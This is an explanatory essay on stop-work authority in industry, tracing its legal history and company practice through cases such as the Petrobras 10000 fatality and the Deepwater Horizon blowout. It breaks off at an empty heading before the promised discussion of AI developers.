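# Stop-work authority in oil, gas, chemical and construction work, and what an equivalent would need at AI developers

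## What stop-work authority is and where it came from

Stop-work authority allows anyone on a site, whatever their rank or employer, to halt work they believe is dangerous. Companies in oil and gas, chemicals, shipping and construction commonly grant it, and in a few industries the law now requires them to.

On the morning of 11 March 2015, the crew of the towing vessel *Gregory* were about to load a tank barge when Von Smith, the tankerman who handled the cargo transfer, noticed another company's workers nearby. He checked with the dock supervisor, who confirmed that they would do no "hot work" (work with flame or sparks) during loading. Marine Link reported that Smith saw one of them preparing to light a cutting torch a short time later and immediately shut down the transfer. A quick meeting followed to discuss what had happened. The crew later received a safety award for the shutdown,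 according to Maritime Professional's *Shell Presents Crewmember Safety Awards*.

Smith did not run the dock, and the man with the torch did not work for Smith's company. A supervisor had assured Smith that there would be no flame. When Smith saw that the assurance no longer held, he stopped before discussing it.

A worker can stop a job without showing that it is dangerous. The International Marine Contractors Association's *Crew member stopped unsafe cargo operations* describes a ship's second officer who halted a lift from the quay because the wire had no colour code and the metal box had no valid certification marks. He asked the client's lifting supervisor for proof that the gear was sound. He received none, and the box stayed on the quay. The box may have been safe to lift, but it was up to the people who wanted it lifted to show that.

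Definitions differ on whether workers have a duty to stop unsafe work or only a right to. *Stop Work Authority*, from the well-control company Wild Well, gives all operator and contractor staff "the responsibility and authority" to stop work that may present a hazard, with no restart until someone has reviewed the activity and found it safe. SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, writes of a "responsibility and obligation". *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), from the industrial union United Steelworkers, calls it a right and tells the union's local branches to keep the word "obligation" out of their contracts. American law puts the duty to provide a safe workplace on the employer, and if workers have an obligation to stop, the company can blame them after an accident for not stopping. That is a fair worry, although a duty can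 also be useful because someone who must stop the job doesn't have to apologize for it. The union also treats the authority as a backstop and would much rather the employer removed the hazard.

### Refusing, directing, ordering, tripping

A worker who refuses a task stops only their own work. Staff rules at NIST, the US standards institute, allow employees to "stop their own work" if, among other conditions, they reasonably and genuinely believe the task could kill or seriously injure them and they have already asked a manager to remove the danger. *Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016) describes a refusal by Anthony Gonzales, a contractor's superintendent at a plant in West Texas. His crew was about to weld inside the plant when they smelled gas, and monitors confirmed a leak three to four feet from the weld. The plant's staff laid a wet blanket over the leak and said the spot was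 safe, but Gonzales would not let his six people work there. A refusal alone does not bind anyone else, so the plant could in principle have looked for another crew.

Gonzales was also the boss of those six, so he was partly using a supervisor's ordinary power to direct work. A supervisor can also use that power to keep work going. In a California utility trench, a worker noticed a large crack in an unprotected wall, and he and a colleague were told to use caution and continue. The 14-foot wall collapsed and killed a man, as ISHN reported in *Fatal results after a crack in a trench wall* (2019). *Trench Safety*, from the safety library eLCOSH, describes a crew that got out in time. A consultant saw cracks in the ground and warned the foreman, the employer ordered everyone out, and the sides gave way ten minutes later. The consultant could only recommend action. In both trenches, the workers'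 lives depended on how the person in charge responded to a warning. Under stop-work authority, the decision to stop does not depend on that chain of command.

A regulator's stop order comes from outside the company and has legal force, so the employer cannot overrule it the way a foreman can overrule a labourer. But an inspector has to see the danger first. Underground Infrastructure, in *Quick-thinking inspector pulls crews from collapsing trench in Washington*, reported that a state inspector, Tyler Barrick, happened to be driving past a sewer job and stopped it after watching a 12-foot trench cave in about 20 times around the workers.

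An automatic emergency shutdown requires no judgement when it acts. Engineers choose a limit in advance, such as a pressure or a gas concentration, and the system shuts down the equipment when an instrument reads beyond it. It acts faster than any person and regardless of the schedule, but it covers only what someone thought to measure, and no pressure gauge would have registered the man with the cutting torch. Plants also have manual emergency shutdowns. The United Steelworkers point out that US rules for sites with highly hazardous chemicals require employers to write down when a shutdown is necessary and to assign it to qualified operators. Crane operators on US construction sites have a somewhat wider power to stop and refuse loads whenever they have a safety concern, until a qualified person has settled it. Both powers belong to people in particular jobs, so a passing electrician has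 neither.

### Who controls a dangerous job

The operator is the company that runs a facility and answers to the regulator for it. It hires contractors to do much of the hands-on work, such as drilling, welding, lifting and maintenance. Under the US offshore rules in the Federal Register (2013), the operator must verify that contractors' staff have the necessary training and must agree on safety practices with each contractor in writing before work begins. But a contractor's welder who stops a job is still stopping work that a customer is paying the welder's employer to do.

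On an offshore installation, the operator designates a person in charge. US rules also use the term "ultimate work authority" for the one person on the facility who has the final say on operational safety at a given time, including whether stopped work may resume. The principal contractor on a building site has a similar but looser role, coordinating safety among several employers.

Before a hazardous task, the crew normally does a job safety analysis, which lists the steps of the job, what could go wrong at each, and what they will do about it. Offshore in the United States, the crew's immediate supervisor conducts the analysis, the supervisor and everyone taking part in the job sign it, and the person in charge of the facility approves and signs it. The crew may reuse an analysis for a recurring job, but the person in charge must first consider whether the people, procedures, equipment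 or surroundings have changed. Some companies told the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), that these requirements were too onerous. BSEE answered that skipped or incomplete analyses, and analyses that left out some of the parties, had contributed to accidents and violations.

The analysis also helps anyone thinking of stopping work, because it is a written record of what the crew assumed when they started. If the wind, the crew or the equipment no longer matches that record, a worker can point to the difference, which is easier than defending a bad feeling.

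A permit to work is written permission from whoever controls an area to do a particular hazardous task at a stated place and for a limited time. Its main use is to keep incompatible jobs apart. Under a permit system, people routinely check who else is working in the area and whether they will have a flame. Smith's question to the dock supervisor was an informal version of that check.

A permit system can fail at the same time as other safeguards. IMCA's *Control of sub-contractor personnel* (2015) describes subcontractors on a vessel who were lifting with uncertified equipment and running their slings over sharp edges of the ship's frames. They had done no planning or inspection, and their supervisor was absent when the lift started. The vessel's crew had issued a permit without checking the job plan or the certificates. IMCA reports that neither the crew nor the contractors used the stop-work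 policy, and that the people involved did not know their lifting practices were dangerous. Staff from the shore office, who happened to be visiting, stopped the job. The right to stop work did not help the people involved because they saw nothing wrong, and the signed permit may well have made the lift look more orderly than it was.

### From leaving danger to stopping the job

The legal history of stop-work authority starts with a narrower right, that of a worker to leave a dangerous task. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour treaties, adopted its *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (Convention 155) on 22 June 1981, and it came into force on 11 August 1983. Article 13 protects a worker who leaves a task because he reasonably believes it puts his own life or health in "imminent and serious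 danger". Under Article 19(f), he must report the situation to his immediate supervisor at once, and the employer cannot require workers to return while the danger continues.

Whether a worker could leave on his own judgement or only after a decision by the employer was one of the most hotly debated questions in the drafting, according to a survey of national practice by the ILO (2009). The compromise favoured the worker's own judgement and left the details to each country. The article protects the worker only from "undue consequences", which the drafters took to mean unfair or unreasonable ones, with courts to decide what that covered. Almost three decades after the drafting, the ILO's experts still found a significant number of countries where a worker's protection for leaving depended on a decision by a safety officer or a supervisor. Sri Lanka's employers' federation regarded the provision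 as an obstacle to ratifying the Convention.

Even when fully applied, Article 13 lets a worker walk away from a dangerous machine but does not let him stop it. He must also believe that he himself is in danger, so the article does not apply if he is safe and sees a colleague under a swinging load.

The ILO's *Convention concerning safety and health in construction* (1988), also called Convention 167, introduced a duty to stop the operation. The ILO adopted it on 20 June 1988, and it took effect on 11 January 1991. The full text is in the ILO's handbook for inspectors, *Inspecting Occupational Safety and Health in the Construction Industry* (2009). Article 12(1) repeats the right to leave and requires workers to inform their supervisor immediately. Article 12(2) adds the new duty. Where there is an imminent danger to workers, the employer "shall take immediate steps to stop the operation"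 and evacuate people as appropriate. This duty applies whenever the danger exists, regardless of what a worker believes.

Under Convention 167, the employer on a building site must stop the job when there is danger, but a worker who sees the danger can get the job stopped only by reporting it to the supervisor. If the supervisor ignores the report, the employer is in breach but the work continues, as happened at the California trench. Where many employers share a site, Article 8 makes the principal contractor responsible for coordinating safety and, if he is absent, requires him to nominate a competent person there with the "authority and means" to do it. Each employer remains responsible for its own workers.

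In 1993 the ILO went further for plants that hold large quantities of hazardous substances. Article 20(e) of the *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993) lets workers "if necessary interrupt the activity" when their training and experience give them reason to believe that a major accident is imminent. They may tell the supervisor afterwards, and the employer may not put them at a disadvantage for it. This is recognisably stop-work authority, well before the offshore rules of the 2010s. However, it applies only "within the scope of their job", it covers major accidents such as fires, explosions and large releases rather than individual injuries such as a fall from a ladder, and it binds only the countries that ratify the convention.

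Company programmes dropped most of those limits. The 1981 right covered workers' own situations and required imminent and serious danger, but it has since spread to anyone's work and now requires only doubt. The United Steelworkers quote BP as undertaking to "empower anyone to stop a job if something doesn't seem right". Southern Company, an American electricity utility, lets employees and contractors stop single tasks or whole group operations when the control of a risk "is not clearly established or understood". The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' body that chemical and oil companies fund, advises giving every employee the authority to stop work if they have "any doubts about safety".

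An employer that grants stop-work authority by policy can also ignore it. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade body, says all workers in the industry have this authority, but the union notes that the institute offers no evidence. The union also says there are few studies of these programmes in the United States.

Binding rules followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. On 5 April 2013, BSEE published a rule requiring offshore operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work, and it took effect that June. Some commenters wanted the programmes to stay voluntary, noting that people in past offshore accidents had hesitated to stop work for fear of reprisal. BSEE did not consider this a reason to leave the matter to the companies. Company policies had lowered the threshold for stopping work to "doubt", but the rule raised it to an "imminent risk or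 danger". In 2017 California gave refinery operators in charge of a process unit the power to shut it down without management's permission. The union's 2022 statement that no law mandates stop-work authority is therefore too broad, though it still holds for most American workplaces on land.

The international baseline has barely changed. In June 2022 the ILO's conference declared a safe and healthy working environment a fundamental right at work and named Convention 155 in the decision (ILO, 2023). Malaysia's safety department quotes the convention's Article 13 in its handbook's section on workers' rights (DOSH, 2026). Article 13 still gives workers only a right to leave. Whether they can stop anyone else's job depends on the country, the industry and often the employer.

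People who have stop-work authority do not always use it. On 16 November 2012, hydrocarbons ignited on the West Delta 32 platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The operator, Black Elk, had a written procedure for hot work that called for an inspection of the area and gas detectors. A federal panel found no evidence that anyone had taken those precautions or that any worker had used their stop-work authority "despite apparent anomalies", according to ISHN's *Welding hazards can be lethal in offshore drilling*. In *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, the insurance publisher IRMI doubts that the policy works as well as intended at construction companies.

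## How a company stop-work programme operates

Stop-work programmes follow much the same sequence across companies. Someone stops the job and notifies whoever is in charge. The crew makes the site safe, and people who understand the task find out what is wrong and correct it. Somebody then approves the restart, and the company follows up so that the problem doesn't recur elsewhere.

Suppose a subcontractor is using a crane to lift an old fuel tank out of the ground at a filling station. The lift plan gives the empty tank's weight as 6 tonnes, and the crane can lift 10 tonnes at that reach. The tank rises a foot and the indicator in the cab reads 8.2 tonnes. The crane is still within its limit, so no alarm sounds.

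### From the stop to the restart

Anyone on site can stop the lift, including an electrician who glances at the cab. Chevron's *retail permitting and contractor awareness* (2017), a training deck for contractors at filling stations, lists changed conditions and changes to the work plan among the reasons to stop. It also suggests pausing when things seem "ok", for instance after lunch. Chevron classes any lift above 75% of the crane's capacity as critical, and one of its representatives must review it before it starts. The tank puts the crane at 82% instead of the planned 60%, so the crew is making a critical lift that nobody has reviewed, though they may be tempted to carry on because 8.2 is less than 10.

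Whoever stops the lift warns the people near the load and then tells the person in charge. *The Power of "Stop Work Authority"* (Judd, 2015) describes the order at the Chevron refinery Judd managed, where people discussed the concern, then notified the person in charge of the work, then held a review. J.J. White's *Stop Work Authority Roles & Responsibilities* makes the construction contractor's employees and subcontractors responsible for reporting every stop and has foremen check that they do. Stops easily go unreported because a crew that settles the matter in two minutes has little reason to write it down, and the next crew then lifts the next tank with the same wrong weight on the plan.

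Making the site safe after a stop can mean moving equipment again. If a crane stops with a tank hanging from it, the tank is still a hazard, and the operator and signaller would normally clear people away and lower it. Oxy's *Basic Safety Requirements* (2022), the site rules of the oil company Occidental, prohibit anyone from being under a suspended load and call for ropes and push poles to control it. The electrician may not know any of this, so he has to be able to call the stop and leave the next step to people who do.

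Then someone has to find out where the extra 2.2 tonnes came from. It could be water in the tank, wet soil stuck to it, or a pipe that nobody disconnected. ConocoPhillips' *Life Saving Rules Standard* requires crews to reassess the hazards after any change in scope or conditions and to check that the safeguards work before they restart. The cause is often mundane. A Chevron Canada witness told Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, that many stops on an offshore well happened because a worker was unclear about his duties or how the job was coordinated, and others because the first job safety analysis had missed a hazard. The people who wrote that analysis usually review it too, which is a weakness because they may settle for the first plausible explanation.

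A correction should change how the job is done. At the California trench, "use caution" changed nothing. bp's *Contractor information* describes a better correction, made after a contractor asked the crew of a hydrovac truck, which digs with water and suction, to do a dry run near overhead power lines. The truck could not tip safely with the waste boxes where they stood, so the waste hauler came back and moved them so that the truck would sit parallel to the lines and more than 10 feet away. The contractor also put up flagged goal posts below the lowest line. For the tank, the crew might pump out the water and weigh the tank again, or bring a larger crane.

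A named person needs to approve the restart, but written procedures are often vague about who that is. NOAO's *Stop Work Policy & Program* (2017), from the US national astronomy observatory, forbids work to resume until all concerns "have been adequately addressed", but that rule doesn't name who judges this. Chevron's *Work Authorization OE Standard* comes closer, since no work may begin without authorisation and each business unit must list the tasks that need a higher-level approver. If the tank is still above 75% of capacity, Chevron's representative would have to review the new plan. If nobody is named to approve the restart, the decision tends to fall to the foreman, whose schedule is slipping. US offshore rules deal with this by designating a person with ultimate work authority.

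Companies can easily skip follow-up because it happens after the pressure has gone. Judd says Chevron reviews the circumstances of a stop and shares the lessons. In the tank case, that would mean checking whether other stations' lift plans also assume empty tanks.

### What companies promise

Chevron sets out its terms for outside firms in *Contractor and Supplier Expectations* (2023) and its internal requirements in *Control of Work* (2022). bp's equivalent is *Our code* (2026). Transocean, which drills wells for oil companies, describes its "Time Out for Safety" on its public *Safety* page. The table compares these with J.J. White's terms.

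| Company | Who it covers | Trigger | Right or duty | Reprisal | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron (operator) | Employees, suppliers and contractors | Hazards or risks that could threaten safety or the environment | Authority and responsibility | "Without personal consequence" | Person in charge hears of the stop and others review it; Judd names no approver |
| bp (operator) | Employees, officers and directors; contractors "expected and encouraged" to act consistently with the code | Work you "consider" unsafe | Duty | Retaliation counts as misconduct | No approver in the code's safety rules |
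| Transocean (drilling contractor) | Every employee | Anything that does not "look, smell or feel right" | Obligation | No promise on the page | No approver on the page |
| JJ White (construction contractor) | Employees and subcontractors | "When warranted" | Responsibility | Foremen must honour requests to stop | Foremen work to resolve issues first |

All four treat stopping as a duty. Occidental gives people the "right, obligation, authority and responsibility" to stop. In *Safety and environment*, Shell expects everyone working for it to intervene when work may appear unsafe.

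Triggers vary more, and the differences matter to someone deciding in a few seconds. The Swiss builder Implenia sets the lowest threshold, with the line "In case of doubt I say STOP!" in its *Safety Rules* (2020). The highest is in the *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) of SLAC, an American physics laboratory, which gives every worker authority to stop work for conditions that threaten "imminent danger". J.J. White's phrase "when warranted" leaves room for a foreman to argue afterwards that a stop was not warranted.

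The wording of a stop-work policy is weak evidence of how a site runs. J.J. White's sentence assigning the duty to stop is nearly word for word the observatory's, so both organisations seem to have worked from the same template and may not have thought hard about specific hazards such as cranes.

### Joining two sets of rules

When an operator hires a drilling contractor, each company brings its own permits, safety rules and ideas about who is in charge. The industry's common framework for managing offshore safety is RP 75, a standard the American Petroleum Institute (API) first published in 1993. The fourth edition, *Safety and Environmental Management System for Offshore Operations and Assets* (2019), covers risk assessment, procedures, safe work practices and changes to equipment or methods, among other topics, and lets companies decide how to meet its expectations. It does not list stop-work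 authority as a separate element. US federal offshore regulations, available on eCFR, require operators to meet or exceed RP 75 and add stop-work authority as a separate element.

RP 75 has an element on interfaces, the points where one company's system meets another's. Companies usually manage these with a bridging document, an agreement on whose rules apply to each activity and who is responsible for what. To cover work stoppages, it needs to specify whose procedure the crew follows, whom they notify and who can approve the restart. On land, Chevron puts its requirements into contracts and, according to its process for managing contractors, makes each main contractor responsible for its subcontractors' compliance. A worker three contracts removed from the client may therefore know only what his employer has taught him about the client's rules.

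One alternative is a single shared procedure. Under the US Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2014), all contractors at the Hanford site in Washington State approved one binding stop-work procedure that covers every employee on the site, regardless of employer. Shell adopted a partial version in 2022, according to its *Our approach to safety*, when it replaced its own Life-Saving Rules with industry-wide ones so that staff and contractors would work to the same rules. With a common procedure, crews don't have to reconcile different companies' procedures, but it is harder to arrange for a drillship that changes clients.

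### Time-outs on the *Petrobras 10000*

A death in the Gulf of Mexico in 2017 shows that the paperwork can achieve little. The American subsidiary of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras had hired Transocean to run the drillship *Petrobras 10000*. BSEE's *Investigation of December 2, 2017 Fatality* (2019) quotes the companies' bridging document, in which they agreed to "clearly define roles and responsibilities" before work began. The ship had 13 incidents between 19 September and 27 October. Transocean then held a 36-hour safety stand-down and adopted a 17-point plan that stressed time-outs and required a written risk assessment for every job.

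On the night of 1 December a crew was picking up drill pipe with a skate, a machine that carries pipe along rails to the drill floor. Their safety meeting took up to an hour and a half instead of the usual 30 minutes. They wrote down that the skate might strike someone and that people should use a "step back" area. They did not notice that one of the skate's arms passed within about three inches of a steel post. At about 4:40 a.m., the arm crushed a floorhand to death against the post.

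Video from roughly the last hour and a half shows the arm narrowly missing the same man several times. Crew members said they had signalled to him or brought him back when he strayed. The assistant driller described several time-outs when people left the safe area, but BSEE found no sign on the video that anyone stopped the job during those near misses. Moving him solved the problem for a few minutes each time, but a proper stop would have made people ask why he kept ending up there.

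The crew took time-outs all night, whenever a new bundle of pipe was being loaded. By some estimates, these took up about five minutes in every thirty. "Time-out" was the term for stopping a dangerous job, but witnesses described these pauses as breaks. Regular pauses like the ones Chevron recommends are sensible, but they do not replace stopping the job when someone is standing in an unsafe place.

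The crew had also changed the job without a formal review. The ship's automatic anti-collision system prevented them from following the written procedure, so they added a movement, backing the skate away from the well. This took the arm past the post more often, and the man died during one of these movements. When someone finally called out to stop, the skate operator drove the machine the other way, which released the man, before hitting the emergency stop. Pressing the button first would have left him pinned.

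Both companies' rules already forbade standing in the path of moving equipment, so a better bridging document might not have saved him. The crew disagreed about where the safe area was. Some thought it was the whole yellow zone, others a small box with faded green lines, and BSEE judged the diagram on the wall misleading. It is hard for a crew to stop a job over where someone is standing if they haven't agreed which area is safe. Three of the six came from a staffing agency, and none had been on the ship for more than three months.

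The Minerals Management Service, BSEE's predecessor, had investigated a similar death. A pipe-handling machine crushed a spotter against a vertical support after its operator lost sight of him and failed to confirm an all-clear or call a time-out. The investigating panel also faulted Transocean's line management, partly over training. Whatever Transocean did in response, this crew still had no formal training on the skate and had not noticed that it was missing.

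### What a contractor's worker risks

A contract worker who stops a client's job depends on both his employer and the client. His employer can promise not to punish him, but the client can still ask for somebody else next time. If he works through an agency, he can lose work without being dismissed, because the client can choose not to request him again. bp promises no retaliation in a code that binds its own employees. Contractors can use bp's confidential helpline, but that doesn't guarantee them another contract.

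A contractor also has something to lose when one of its workers stops a job. The crane and crew cost money while they wait, and who pays depends on the contract. Chevron audits subcontractors at its filling stations and counts the results towards the main contractor's score. This encourages people to use the authority if auditors give credit for a well-handled stop, but discourages them if managers mostly notice the lost day. Shell wrote in 2015 that it could remove contractors who broke its Life-Saving Rules. A client needs that power to deal with reckless workers, but it also reminds cautious workers that the client decides whether they stay.

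The observatory's policy forbids retribution against "any individual or company", which goes further than most policies. Protecting the company matters because a contractor that fears losing its next contract will pass that fear on to its crew.

### Counting stops

Companies track the use of stop-work authority through reported stops, observation cards, audits and surveys. Dividing stops by hours worked makes comparisons between large and small sites fairer. The drilling contractor Enterprise Offshore asks its people to record risky behaviour on cards, or safe behaviour if they see none, so the number of cards measures how many people fill them in. Transocean audits its management systems at least every 12 months, which can show that a procedure exists and that people keep records.

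Published figures tend to measure stop-work programmes only indirectly. In a 2013 survey at Chevron's Richmond refinery, according to Judd, 93% of participants responded favourably when asked whether employees felt free to stop or pause work. That is encouraging, but it was the company's own survey, and employees who feel free to stop work may still find it hard to do. Transocean reports an 81% fall in its rate of lost-time injuries since 2012, which could have many causes. Neither company gives the number of stops alongside these figures.

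Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a company can't judge the programme without also knowing how often someone should have stopped work. Ten stops in a month might mean that a site had ten dangerous moments and someone acted on all of them, or that it had a hundred and workers missed ninety. A low count could reflect good planning, frightened workers or stops that nobody wrote down. A high count could come from an alert crew, a badly planned job or a manager who wants more cards.

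The crew of the *Petrobras 10000* picked up 71 pipes in bundles of five that night, which implies about 14 time-outs in one shift. That would have looked excellent on a chart of time-outs. The video was a better test because investigators could look for moments when someone should have stopped the job and check whether anyone did.

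## Recognising the moment to stop: Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* could not see the danger beneath them on 20 April 2010, whereas anyone on the deck of the *Petrobras 10000* could see a man standing too close to a moving arm. The top of the *Deepwater Horizon*'s well was a mile below the rig, and the crew could follow what was happening inside it only through pressure readings and the amount of fluid that came back up. That night oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over 87 days.

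The most detailed account of the evening is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by the legal team of the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator split their joint investigation by subject. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) covers the rig as a ship. The *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE, formerly the Minerals Management Service), covers the well. The third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) covers human and organisational causes. The National Academy of Sciences' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* was written by a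 committee asked to find measures to prevent similar accidents.

Many of the men who ran the critical test that evening died. BP's two supervisors on the rig survived but declined to speak to investigators, so the Commission's team relied on BP's notes from its interviews with them, surviving data and other witnesses. The BP witnesses agree with one another, and the Commission's team found nothing that contradicted them, but Transocean disputes their version. They attribute the crucial mistake to a Transocean man who died and so can't give his own account.

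### One barrier and one test

BP, the operator, had finished drilling the Macondo well, about 40 miles off Louisiana. It wanted to seal the well and send the rig, the *Deepwater Horizon*, to its next job. Another rig would come later to prepare the well for production. Transocean owned the *Deepwater Horizon* and employed its drilling crew. Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well.

During drilling, the crew kept the well full of heavy mud, whose weight held back the high-pressure oil and gas under the seabed. Before leaving, they had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter, so the cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold back the oil and gas. BP could have added another plug partway up before the crew removed the mud, as it had on earlier wells, but the Macondo team apparently never considered it.

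The last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. Its annular preventer is a rubber ring that swells to close the gap around the drill pipe, and its blind shear ram can cut the pipe and shut the well completely. The blowout preventer would be open while the crew replaced the mud, so it could prevent a blowout only if somebody noticed oil or gas coming up and closed it in time.

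A negative pressure test checks the cement before anyone relies on it. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure in the surrounding rock, as removing the mud will do later. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero with the valves closed, and nothing flows out with them open. If the pressure climbs, oil or gas is getting in. That morning the crew had run the opposite test, raising the pressure in the well to 2,700 pounds per square inch (psi), and it held for 30 minutes. But that test could not check the cement at the bottom, so the negative test was the only pressure test that could show whether that cement had sealed.

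Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the negative test, the regulator didn't require one, and Transocean didn't train its crews to run the test. The final written procedure contained only the words "[c]onduct negative test", with no expected pressures, criteria for passing or instructions in case of failure. Bob Kaluza, BP's well site leader (its supervisor on the rig) for the day shift, left the test out of his briefing to the crew. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's offshore installation manager, told him he needed to add it. The test went ahead, so a contractor could correct the client at least on that occasion.

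### Five hours of readings

The crew could measure the pressure in the well through the drill pipe and through a separate pipe called the kill line. Both led to the same closed-off space, so the two readings should have matched. The National Commission's investigators compare the pipes to two straws in a glass of water.

At 4:53 p.m. the crew closed the annular preventer to begin the test. The drill pipe pressure read 2,325 psi, about 700 psi too high. Nobody in the drill shack, the driller's control room, seems to have calculated the expected pressure, so the reading didn't alert them. They lowered the pressure to 1,250 psi to match the kill line, then opened a valve connecting the kill line to the well. The pressure then jumped to 1,400 psi in the drill pipe and fell to 645 psi in the kill line.

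The probable cause was the spacer, a fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart while the crew pumps one in behind the other. BP had made its spacer from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock. Once that material had been through the well, BP could dump it at sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The Commission's team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before. Some of it had probably ended up below the preventer, where it could block the kill line. The crew could have taken the time to open the preventer, pump in more seawater to push the spacer out and start again, but they did not.

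At about 5:10 p.m. the men on the rig floor were shining a flashlight into the riser, the pipe between the rig and the seabed, because its fluid level was falling. The annular preventer was leaking. Around then, visiting BP and Transocean executives came through the drill shack with Harrell and Randy Ezell, the senior toolpusher (a supervisor of the drilling crew). One of the executives, Daun Winslow of Transocean, saw that the crew was confused and asked Harrell and Ezell to stay and help. Harrell told the crew to tighten the preventer, and the leak stopped. The repair was sensible, but it also gave everyone an innocent explanation for the odd readings so far.

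The Coast Guard's investigators were more critical of the tour. A senior member of the drilling crew told them he would have been on the drill floor during key tests if he hadn't been showing the executives around.

The table shows what happened each time the crew let pressure out of the well, before and after they fixed the leak.

| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe pressure afterwards | With sound cement |
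|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Opened the drill pipe, could not get it below 260 psi, closed it | 1,262 psi | 0 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe to 0, getting back 15 barrels of water | 773 psi and still rising | 0, with 3 to 5 barrels back |
| 5:53 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe to 0 through the kill line | 1,400 psi within 30 to 40 minutes | 0 |
| 7:15 p.m. | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes and saw no flow | 1,400 psi | 0 |

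One expert called the rise to 1,400 psi a "conclusive failure". Later analysis showed that the crew would have seen roughly the same pressure if there had been no cement at the bottom of the well.

The people in the drill shack saw that 1,400 psi was a cause for concern. Kaluza was there with Don Vidrine, who was relieving him for the night, and Lee Lambert, a BP trainee. Jason Anderson, the night toolpusher, Dewey Revette, the driller, and Stephen Curtis, an assistant driller, were there from Transocean. According to the BP witnesses, Anderson attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber ring from above and passed its pressure into the well below. He said it happened all the time, and Revette said he had seen it too. Lambert asked about it and accepted the answer.

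Every industry expert the Commission's team consulted said that no such effect exists. The crew also had reason to reject the explanation at the time, because the pressure came back every time they bled the pipes. If the mud had been squeezing the well through the rubber, bleeding the pipes would have released that pressure permanently.

Vidrine wanted another test, on the kill line. BP's permit specified the kill line, but the investigators think he was also worried about the drill pipe. He kept talking about the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe for so long that the crew found it "humorous". The kill line then showed no flow and no pressure for half an hour, probably because something had blocked it. The drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Shortly before 8 p.m. the group accepted the kill-line result and declared the test a success.

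Anyone in that room could have objected to going on. By industry practice the well site leader decides whether a test has passed, so the decision was Vidrine's, but the crew had the authority to stop work if they recognised a safety concern. Nobody phoned BP's engineers in Houston for advice. John Guide, who led the well team there, later said he would have expected a call about readings like these. At 8:52 p.m., with the next job well under way, Vidrine did speak to Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer who had the rig's data on his screen. Vidrine mentioned problems with the test and said they had resolved them, and there is no sign that Hafle pressed him about it.

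### Seawater in, oil and gas up

The crew started pumping seawater into the well at 8:02 p.m. By about 8:50 the fluid in the well was too light to hold back the reservoir, and oil and gas began to enter, which drillers call a kick. Revette and Curtis were responsible for spotting kicks, as was Joseph Keith, a mudlogger (a technician who monitors a well's data) from Halliburton's subsidiary Sperry Drilling.

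The basic check is to compare how much fluid goes into the well with how much comes out. The volume going in is the number of pump strokes multiplied by the volume per stroke. If more than that comes back, fluid is flowing into the well from the rock around it. Normally the crew can check this on a screen that shows the total volume in the rig's mud tanks. That night the crew was drawing water straight from the sea, switching the returning mud from one tank to another and emptying other tanks past the flow meter, so they could no longer use that total to make the comparison. They could still have calculated the difference by hand, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone did.

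At 9:01 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe began to rise. It should have kept falling, because light seawater was replacing heavy mud. By 9:08 it had risen about 100 psi. Keith had told Curtis he was taking a short break. When he came back, he looked over the data he had missed and noticed nothing wrong. The change would have looked slight on a screen of trend lines.

The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 p.m. for a planned check on the returning fluid. Keith looked at a video feed of the return line and saw no flow, although the flow meter showed fluid coming out for about a minute longer than usual. Vidrine, on the rig floor, also thought everything looked fine. Over the next six minutes the drill pipe pressure rose by another 250 psi with the pumps off. This was a good moment to stop, since the crew only had to leave the pumps off until somebody could explain the rise. Vidrine ordered the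 pumping to resume and went back to his office to do paperwork. The crew was now sending the returning fluid overboard, which bypassed Keith's flow meter and gas sensors.

At about 9:20 p.m. Ezell phoned the drill shack to ask how things were going. "It's going fine," Anderson told him.

By 9:27 p.m. the kill line read about 800 psi and the drill pipe about 2,500. Revette and Anderson noticed the difference, and at 9:30 the crew shut down the pumps to investigate. That stopped the job, but oil and gas kept entering the well. To make the well safe, they needed to close the blowout preventer. Instead they watched the pressure climb by about 550 psi in five minutes and then had a floorhand open a valve to release it. When he closed the valve, the pressure rose quickly by about 600 psi.

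They apparently never did a flow check, looking at the return line with the pumps off to see whether anything was coming out. If they had, they would have seen that the well was flowing. They also did not call Keith, Ezell, Harrell or Vidrine. The ship's chief mate, who had come to ask about the timing of a cement job, found them concerned but calm. Anderson told him it would take a little longer to work out the pressure difference.

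The Commission's team calculates that the crew had 10 to 13 minutes between noticing the difference and seeing mud on the rig floor. At the start of that period the oil and gas had not reached the riser, and closing the preventer then would have kept them out. Anderson closed the annular preventer at 9:41 p.m., when mud was already reaching the rig floor or about to. By then gas was above the preventer, so no equipment on the seabed could stop it. The first explosion came at 9:49.

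### Disconnecting the rig

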